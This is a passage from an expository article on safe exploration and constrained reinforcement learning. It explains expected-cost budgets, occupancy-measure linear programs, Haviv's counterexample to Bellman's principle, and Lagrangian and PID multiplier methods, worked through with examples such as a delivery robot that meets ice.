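# Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning in rare and unvisited states

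## Background: learning by trial and error when some errors do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for what follows, without being shown the right behaviour. Training makes actions that score well more likely. The approach suits tasks where judging behaviour is easier than producing it, and it has yielded programs that play Go above human level and controllers for complicated robots. Outside a game or a simulator, however, some of the trials do damage. Safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem. Its most common formal tool, constrained reinforcement learning, gives the agent a second score for harm and limits how high that score may go.

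### One robot and the basic vocabulary

A small navigation task can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It comes from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 and that Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simple robot turns and drives on a flat floor. One circle on the floor is the goal, which moves somewhere else when the robot enters it. Other circles are hazards. They do not block the robot, so driving straight through one is often quicker than going around it.

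The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the goal and hazards are. The *action* is how hard the robot turns and drives. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. The world may be partly random, so P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The *reward* is the score for a step; here the robot earns points for moving towards the goal and more for reaching it. An *episode* is one run, which starts with a freshly drawn layout of goal and hazards and ends at a time limit. The *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

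The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Two episodes under the same policy can have different returns because the layout and the transitions vary. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore meant to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average over the episodes the policy might produce.

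To improve a policy, the algorithm needs to estimate which actions helped. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*. If the robot faces a hazard in a state where V(s) = 10, and turning left has Q(s, a) = 10.5, then turning left has an advantage of 0.5 and training makes it more likely. In any sizable task these values aren't known exactly, so a second neural network, the *critic*, estimates them from experience. The quality of that experience limits how accurate the estimates can be.

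*Exploration* means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither epsilon-greedy nor the common alternative of treating everything unexplored as promising tries to avoid dangerous situations. A simulated robot that drives into a hazard only loses points, but a real one may break or get stuck somewhere it cannot leave. A little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid such harm. The paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

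Algorithms also differ in where their experience comes from. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so it needs new ones after every update. An *off-policy* algorithm can reuse old episodes or learn from those that another policy produced. *Offline* learning uses only a fixed dataset. According to *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe driving methods, standard on-policy constrained methods need tens of millions of interactions, each of which could cause an accident if the training happens in the real world. Offline training adds no accidents, but the agent cannot check its guesses about actions that are missing from the dataset.

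### Why cost is separate from reward

The obvious way to keep the robot out of hazards is to subtract points when it enters one. Driving research usually does something similar. The simplest safety term in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a negative reward, set by hand, if the car collides and zero otherwise.

The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a careful robot reaches 10 goals per episode and never enters a hazard, while a reckless one cuts through hazards, reaches 14 goals and spends 20 steps inside them. With one point per goal and a penalty w for each step in a hazard, the careful robot scores 10 and the reckless one scores 14 − 20w. The reckless robot scores higher whenever w is below 0.2. To calculate that threshold in advance, the designer would need the figures 10, 14 and 20, which describe policies that training has yet to find. Setting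 w well above 0.2 causes a different problem. At w = 0.5, a beginner that reaches one goal and spends 30 steps in hazards scores −14, while a robot that never moves scores zero, so the beginner may learn to stay put. Ray and colleagues describe how too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, while too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything.

Some published reward functions have penalized crashes far too lightly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the score of a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with the score of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher score, because the points for progress before the collision outweighed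 the penalty.

Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before each reward function ranked staying parked above driving. They calculated the break-even probability p of a successful trip from G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash), where G is the total score of a trip. Even the strictest of the nine functions ranked driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply. A light penalty can also be useful, because a heavy one can stop a poor driver from practising at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves, but someone must still know the proper level. All eight research teams that explained their design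 process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

That search can take many training runs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from ordinary classification, outside reinforcement learning, in which at least half of a network's weights had to be zero. Finding a penalty that met this requirement without overshooting took seven complete training runs, compared with one for a method that worked with the limit directly. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that a penalty weight sets a rate of exchange between performance and the requirement, rather than the level the designer wants. Sometimes no weight gives that level. If the robot's only options are the two styles of driving above, and the designer would accept five steps per episode in hazards, no value of w produces that amount, because the preferred policy jumps from 20 steps to none at w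 = 0.2. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because raising it visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning.

Constrained reinforcement learning therefore records harm separately from reward. *Cost* is a nonnegative number that measures harm or rule-breaking at a step. In Safety Gym it is normally 1 when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a *budget* d, the largest cost the constraint allows, and the algorithm looks for the highest return within it. A budget of five hazard steps per episode sets the same limit whether a goal is worth one point or a hundred.

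Someone still has to decide what should count as harm. Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour into the cost function, which somebody has to write and can get wrong. They reply that cost functions can be learned from human feedback, just as reward functions can, and that prohibitions probably transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They acknowledge that this second point is a conjecture, though it is a plausible one. For some quantities, a penalty is the right tool. Fuel use, for example, can usually be traded against speed, with no level at which it becomes unacceptable.

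### What "safe exploration" can mean

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's aim as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Safety during training and safety during deployment are separate requirements, and work called safe exploration does not always make clear which one it addresses.

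One demand is that the agent do little harm while it learns. Reinforcement learning has traditionally focused on the final policy, as *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes, but an agent may crash many times before it learns a good one. Those crashes hurt nobody in a simulator, but they are the main concern when training happens on a road. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues measure this kind of safety by the average cost per step over all of training. However, much benchmark work looks only at the return and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes.

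Another demand is that the finished policy be safe under the conditions it was trained in. To test this, researchers stop training, run the policy on fresh episodes from the same distribution, and add up the cost. Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode, so the robot constantly faces arrangements of hazards it has never seen. These layouts still count as training conditions because they all come from one distribution.

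The hardest requirement is that the finished policy be safe in situations unlike those it was trained in. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call distributional shift. Their example is a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and is then moved to an office. There it might also meet a pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap.

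Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much safety is lost under such a change. They trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals in a diabetes simulator, using one simulated patient for each age group and type of diabetes, then tried the policies on nine other patients whose bodies responded differently. They measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used method, that share fell from 87% on the training patient to 77% on the others. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. The eighth lost nothing, but it had kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on the training patient. Training on one patient is a severe test, and a more varied training group might well narrow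 the gap. Even so, good results on the training patient did not show how much worse a policy would do on others.

An agent can meet one of these demands and fail another. A robot that crashes ten thousand times in simulation may later drive perfectly in layouts of the same kind. If a robot never leaves a small, well-understood area, it may do no harm in training but not have learned how to act elsewhere. The demands can also apply at the same time. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) deals with the first run of an existing policy in a new environment, before any adaptation, when the agent faces unfamiliar conditions and may still be learning.

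### A short history

The mathematics of constraints is older than the learning methods that now use it. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* appeared in 1999. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one chapter covers control of a single-server queue. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs with budgets to the standard model of states, actions, transitions and rewards described above. The book's main tools, such as linear programming, compute a policy from known transition probabilities. A controller that has these probabilities does not need to explore, so the problem of harm during learning does not arise.

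Researchers in reinforcement learning, where the agent does have to explore, tried several definitions of safety. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Heger (1994) on worst-case returns and Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) on limiting the probability of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, started from how people learn. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that switching off the engine is harmless. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore called exploration safe if the agent keeps a way back to where it started, with a probability that the user chooses. Ray and colleagues later objected that this definition rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

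In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety. They observed that engineers often get by with a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, and that such rules work as long as the designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. They also noted that nobody had yet tested the existing risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks.

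Methods for deep networks followed quickly. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, which trains a neural-network policy under a cost budget and limits how much each update can change the policy. In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They also tested Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty on cost during training instead of fixing it beforehand. The comparison by Kwon and colleagues also includes later algorithms, from 2020 to 2022. Some of these correct an update after it has broken the constraint, and one alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

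These methods all limit an average taken over the episodes that the agent meets in training. Some dangerous situations are so rare that they barely affect that average, and others never occur in training. How dangerously can an agent behave in such situations while still satisfying its training constraint? And how much performance must a designer give up to get a stricter guarantee, one that covers every state or holds with probability one?

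## What a limit on expected cost does and does not require

How much danger a training constraint permits depends on what exactly it limits. The standard constraint limits a single number that describes the whole policy. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), as Kushwaha and colleagues define it, every step has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), and every policy π has an expected total of each:

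J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

As before, E is the average over possible episodes. The agent must maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget. A policy that stays within the budget is *feasible*.

This constraint limits the expected cost calculated from the start of the episode. It sets no separate limit on what the policy does in a particular state, at a particular step or in a single episode.

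### Turning the problem into a linear program

J_C is awkward to work with directly, because changing one action also changes which states come later. The *occupancy measure* gets around this. For each state and action, it gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. If x is 0.03 for driving straight ahead inside a hazard, the robot spends 3% of its time doing that, with early steps counting for more than late ones. The expected reward at any step is a sum over states and actions, each weighted by its probability. Adding up the steps, as Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, does, gives

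J_R(π) = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

J_C(π) = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Nobody can choose the shares freely, since the robot has to get into a state before it can spend time there. If ρ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, then every state must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ρ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side adds up the episodes that start there and the arrivals from one step earlier. All these expressions are linear in x, so the CMDP becomes a *linear program*: find the nonnegative numbers x(s, a) that give the highest return, satisfy the equation above for every state, and keep the cost within d. Solving it takes known transition probabilities, as in Altman's book, and a manageable number of states. Deep reinforcement learning usually has neither,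 but the linear program still defines the optimum that its algorithms are looking for.

Dividing the solution's x(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability π(a | s). Where that total is zero, the division is undefined, and Szepesvári picks arbitrary probabilities. The optimum therefore does not determine what the policy does in any state it never reaches.

### Two roads

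A small example shows what the solution can look like. A delivery robot can take a long road or a short one. The long road never has ice and earns a reward of 6. The short road earns 10, but on 2% of trips the robot meets ice. It can then brake, which ends the trip with no reward and no cost, or continue, which earns the full 10 at a cost of 1. The budget is d = 0.01 per trip, and trips are short enough to ignore discounting.

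| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost | Expected cost, given ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road | 6 | 0 | no ice |
| Short road, always brake on ice | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Short road, always push on | 10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Short road, push on half the time | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A policy that always pushes on exceeds the budget, and one that always brakes leaves it unused. The best feasible policy, in the last row, always takes the short road and pushes on half the time when it meets ice.

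The linear program explains the coin toss. Let u be the probability that the robot takes the short road, and let w be the probability, per trip, that it meets ice and pushes on. The return is 6(1 − u) + 9.8u + 10w, the expected cost is w, and w cannot exceed 0.02u. The possible pairs (u, w) form a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies. A linear function over such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner, so without a budget some deterministic policy is always among the best. The budget w ≤ 0.01 removes the corner where the robot always pushes on and creates two new ones. At one, the robot takes the short road on half its trips and always pushes on, for a return of 8. At the other, it always takes the short road and pushes on in half the cases of ice, for a return of 9.9.

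Larger problems work the same way. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how much randomisation any one trajectory needs. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum) studies when a randomised policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies. This holds for the robot, so a company could get the same return and cost by telling half of its robots always to push on and the other half always to brake.

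Szepesvári observes that randomised policies raise questions of accountability and explanation, for example in autonomous driving. But the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one, and checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem.

More importantly, once the robot is on ice, its expected cost is 0.5, fifty times the budget, even though braking would reduce it to zero. The policy is still feasible because ice is uncommon.

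### What the budget implies for one episode

A limit on the mean also loosely limits how often individual episodes can have a high cost. Let C be the total cost of an episode. Because C is never negative, *Markov's inequality* guarantees that if the mean of C is at most d, the probability that C is at least kd is at most 1/k. Otherwise, episodes with a total cost of kd or more would be enough on their own to bring the mean above d.

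If the budget is five hazard steps per episode, then at most one episode in ten can have 50 or more, and at most one in a hundred can have 500 or more. For k = 1 the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. A robot that spends six steps in hazards in five of every six episodes and none in the sixth averages exactly five, yet it exceeds the budget in 83% of its episodes. The inequality can also be exact. For the two-road robot, a cost of 1 is 100 times the budget, so at most 1% of trips can cost that much, and exactly 1% do.

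If each visit to an unsafe state costs 1, the inequality implies that the chance of entering an unsafe state at all is no greater than the expected number of visits, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A budget of 0.01 expected visits per episode therefore keeps at least 99% of episodes free of unsafe states. Discounting weakens this protection. With γ = 0.99, a visit 500 steps into the episode adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total, so a policy that always makes one visit at that point, and no others, would still meet the budget. Undiscounted totals avoid that problem, but *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses them, notes that a policy within its expected budget may still take isolated unsafe actions.

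By a similar argument, if a particular situation, such as meeting ice, arises with probability p, the expected cost of the episodes in which it arises can be as high as d/p. For the robot on ice, this limit is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the robot reaches it. If ice appeared on 1% of trips instead of 2%, the robot could push on every time it met ice.

An example of Szepesvári's shows the same dependence on frequency. An agent starts in a left state with probability β and otherwise in a right state, and only the first step counts. In the left state it can stay, for no reward, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. In the right state it earns 1 on both. If β is 0.75, the agent has to stay at least two thirds of the time when it starts on the left. If β is 0.5 or less, it can always move, even though the actions and their consequences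 are the same.

### Haviv's example

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there or on what else might have happened. This is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, under which an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies.

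Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, go through the example in detail, which uses long-run averages instead of totals. The expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From the starting state x, the process moves with equal probability to one of two places. In the first, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever actions are chosen. The second is a state y, where action a leads to a reward of 10 per step and action b leads to a reward of 20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states.

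When the process starts at x, action b is forbidden because the average would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the optimal policy has to choose a. An agent that started at y would choose b, since 10% is within the limit and the reward is twice as high. The policy for x still chooses a at y, even though the 20% branch that ruled out b can no longer occur once the process is there.

Here the constraint makes the policy more cautious at y than seems sensible. Chong and colleagues add an example in which it makes the policy less cautious than seems sensible. Someone buys a lottery ticket and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. Without a win, living modestly means being broke 20% of the time, while buying a yacht raises that to 40%. After a win, the person can save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy squanders the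 winnings, because the win is so unlikely that nothing the winner does can bring the average above 30%.

### Replies and repairs

Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle survives if the limit at the later state takes account of the rest of the average. Suppose the policy reaches y with probability p, and the average cost over all other outcomes is m. The policy is then optimal at y for a modified limit,

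(d − (1 − p) · m) / p

which they describe as the constraint's residual slackness. In Haviv's example this is (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.5 = 5%, which rules out b. For the robot on ice it is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which permits pushing on half the time. For a lottery winner whose chance of winning was 1 in 20, it is 220% of the time, so there is no limit at all. The formula explains the behaviour without making it any more reasonable, and Chong and colleagues doubted that it would satisfy Haviv.

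The same idea leads to a way of planning consistently, which is to include the remaining budget in the state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates why this is needed with two histories that lead to the same place, one that has incurred no cost and one that has used the whole budget of 1. A risky action that costs 1 is within budget only after the first history, and the agent cannot tell from the place alone which history occurred.

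Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, turn this into a general method. The allowance may rise or fall, provided its expected change is zero at every step, and the final cost must never exceed the final allowance. They prove that the new problem is equivalent to the original one. In the example of the two roads, the robot sets out with an allowance of 0.01. If it meets ice, the allowance rises to 0.5; otherwise it drops to zero. On the ice, a coin toss turns the 0.5 into 1 or 0, and the robot pushes on if it gets the 1. The robot now has a consistent plan and never exceeds its allowance, but it pushes on exactly as often as before.

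Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply a similar allowance to a version of the lottery. The chance of winning is 10%, squandering a win leads to certain bankruptcy, and the probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 0.3. They report that the consistent policy is to save whether or not one wins, for an expected satisfaction of 12. By their own figures, however, it is better to squander after a win and save otherwise, which gives a bankruptcy probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and a satisfaction of 14. Tracking the allowance makes this plan consistent, but the winner still squanders the money.

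To change the behaviour, the designer has to change the constraint. Haviv proposed *sample-path* constraints, which must hold with probability one along every path the process might take. These would stop the lottery winner from squandering. In Haviv's example, however, no policy could satisfy them, because half of all paths lead to the place with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the outcomes that decisions can influence. If the two branches beyond y have limits and the unlucky branch has none, action b is optimal from both x and y.

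A less drastic repair still limits expected cost but recalculates it at every step. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with a rover that has to cross a cave. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of rocks, which would cost 10 in wheel damage, and the limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then reports rocks. The expected cost of tunnel A is now 8 and a safe tunnel is available, but the optimal policy enters A anyway. The policy still meets the limit because the expected cost after a report of no rocks is only 2, and the two cases average 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction and attribute it to the form of the constraint rather than to the algorithms that solve the problem.

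Ho and colleagues' remedy requires that, after every possible history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost to come stays within the original limit. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead set a limit on future cost in each state, regardless of the cost already incurred. Under Ho and colleagues' rule, the robot on ice could never push on, because doing so would bring the cost so far to 1. Under Gan and Mandal's rule, with a limit of 0.01 in every state, it could push on once in every hundred encounters with ice.

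Gan and Mandal also show that such a rule can require memory. In their example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, then moves to the same third state, where a profitable action costs 1. One starting state has a limit of 0 and the other a limit of 1. A policy that depends only on the current state must always forgo the profit, while one that also depends on the starting state can take it half the time. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but Gan and Mandal give an efficient algorithm for finding policies with memory, though these may exceed each limit by a small chosen margin.

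### Is the behaviour a defect?

Whether the robot on ice is doing anything wrong depends on whose point of view counts. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trips, of which about 200 meet ice, and the robots push on in about 100 of those. If the cost is wear on tyres, the company cares about the total, so it doesn't matter that the wear all occurs on icy trips. Averaging over the other 9,800 trips is reasonable because they actually take place. Without the averaging, the company would give up deliveries for no benefit it cares about.

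If the cost is an injury to someone standing on the icy road, the average is much harder to defend. That person faces an even chance of injury, and the safety of the other trips does not reduce that risk. Chong and colleagues cite a relevant principle from Shapiro, that a decision should not depend on scenarios the decision maker already knows cannot happen. Gan and Mandal similarly argue that once a robot has reached a crowded area, its collision risk from then on should be acceptable, whatever the average was when it set out.

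Planning again at every state with the original limit can make matters worse. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) describes a traveller who wants a short expected journey and limits its variance. The best initial plan is to go to a junction, check the traffic, and then choose between a direct road and a detour. If the traveller plans again at the junction, they take the detour however heavy the traffic is, and the whole trip takes five minutes longer than a route that was available at the start. This example limits variance, but Ho and colleagues measured a similar loss with expected cost in a simplified version of the cave. The original policy earned a reward of 12.00 and went over its budget in 51% of runs. Planning again at every step removed the violations but cut the reward to 6.12. The policy that respected the recursive limit from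 the start earned 10.00, also without violations.

The robot that keeps going therefore correctly solves the problem as the designer wrote it. If there is a mistake, it is using an average to limit a harm that good outcomes elsewhere cannot offset. A designer who wants the robot to brake on ice has to build that into the constraint, because J_C(π) ≤ d does not require it.

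## Lagrangian methods: putting a price on cost and adjusting it

Deep reinforcement learning can rarely solve the linear program, so it usually enforces a budget by going back to a penalty on cost. This time the algorithm sets the penalty's weight, raising or lowering it during training depending on how the measured cost compares with the budget.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The method replaces the constrained problem with a single score, the *Lagrangian*:

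L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ, which is zero or positive, sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of cost. A policy's score falls by λ for each unit of cost above the budget and rises by λ for each unit below it.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so only J_R − λJ_C matters in choosing between them. Wachi and colleagues point out that if reward and cost have the same discount factor, this difference is itself an expected return, with r − λc as the reward for each step. For a fixed λ, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore do the work. Training alternates between two updates:

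1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy, estimate its cost J_C, and set λ ← max(0, λ + η · (estimated J_C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. The update raises the penalty on harm for the next round when cost is above the budget and lowers it when cost is below. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for harm.

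The delivery robot shows the updates at work. If it takes the short road and pushes on with probability q when it meets ice, its return is 9.8 + 0.2q and its cost is 0.02q. With d = 0.01, the Lagrangian is

L = 9.8 + 0.01λ + 0.02q · (10 − λ)

Below λ = 10, the best choice is always to push on (q = 1). Above 10, it is always to brake (q = 0). The long road scores 6 + 0.01λ, which is worse than braking at any λ. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 300, and assuming that the robot finds the best policy in each round, training goes as follows:

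| Round | λ | Best policy on ice | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | push on | 0.02 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | push on | 0.02 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | push on | 0.02 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | push on | 0.02 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | brake | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | push on | 0.02 | 12 |

From then on, λ alternates between 9 and 12, and the robot switches equally often between a policy that incurs twice the budgeted cost and one that incurs none. On average, the cost is 0.01 and the return is 9.9, which is optimal. With η = 30, λ would alternate between 9.9 and 10.2. The robot would still switch between the same two policies, but it would exceed the budget for the first 34 rounds instead of the first four.

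In practice the cost is an estimate from a limited number of trips. With 100 trips per round, about 13% of rounds would have no ice. In those rounds the estimated cost would be zero, and λ would fall even if the robot still pushed on whenever it could.

### When the price and the budget agree

Let g(λ) be the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. It is never lower than the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return J_R. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes g(λ). Kushwaha and colleagues show that the slope of g is d − J_C, so the multiplier update moves λ in the direction that decreases g.

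For the robot, g(λ) is 10 − 0.01λ up to λ = 10 and 9.8 + 0.01λ after that. Its lowest value is 9.9, the same as the best feasible return. In other constrained problems, the lowest value of g can be higher than the best feasible return, and the difference is called the *duality gap*.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget, a requirement called *Slater's condition*. In their proof, a weighted average of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, whose return and cost are the same weighted averages. The curve of best achievable return against budget therefore never bends upwards, which under Slater's condition is enough to make the gap zero.

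The robot's curve is 9.8 + 10d until the budget d reaches 0.02, where it levels off at 10. The slope before that point, 10, is the balancing multiplier λ. An extra 0.001 of budget therefore raises the return by 0.01, which is why Kushwaha and colleagues call λ a price.

A neural network may not be able to represent the best policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a term proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. When γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies that error by 100. They acknowledge that many policy networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, which is too little to imitate every policy. Uncertainty about transition probabilities can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*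 (2025) gives an example in which the gap closes only if the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value.

### Why the last policy can still break the budget

A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it does not identify the right policy. At λ = 10, the robot scores 9.9 whatever it does on ice, so the correct multiplier gives it no reason to push on half the time rather than always.

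Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that such ties are common. With λ fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary unconstrained one, which always has a deterministic solution. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, several policies must therefore tie at the best λ. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. If both multipliers are 1, all policies score the same. At any other values, the highest-scoring policies break at least one requirement.

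Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trained this agent with small gradient steps. One multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. Stopping such a run yields whichever policy is current at that point.

One remedy is to average the policies from the whole run, but for neural networks this can mean storing every version of the network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after deployment. They prove that if the agent has learned the best policy for each λ, it meets its constraints with probability one. This guarantee covers only the long-run average. The delivery robot would push on during some periods and brake during others, and a single icy trip could still incur a cost of 1.

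### Oscillation and PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why cost often swings above and below the budget during training. The multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, an approach engineers call *integral control*. It rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, λ falls, and the cost climbs again.

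Their correction adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms of PID control. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the original method.

Suppose the budget is 25, K_I is 0.01 and the running total is 100, so λ = 1 while the cost is on budget. If the cost jumps to 45, the original rule raises λ only to 1.2. A proportional term with K_P = 0.1 immediately adds another 2 and removes it as soon as the cost returns to 25. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget.

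Stooke and colleagues saw the original method oscillate or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Increasing its step size reduced the swings but also the returns, because λ jumped between extremes. With proportional control, returns stayed high and violations fell over a wide range of settings. The settings still depend on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the right λ by 10. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to match the reward part. Training then looked nearly the same with rewards ten times larger or smaller.

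PID control addresses the delay between a violation and the response to it, but it cannot stop the switching in the two-road table, where every λ other than 10 leads to one of the two extreme policies. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this work with a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances.

### RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian

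The method extends ordinary reinforcement learning with only a cost signal, an estimate of its total, and one number for each constraint. Stooke and colleagues call it perhaps the most commonly used constrained algorithm. Its main versions differ in how they combine cost with reward and where they get the cost estimate.

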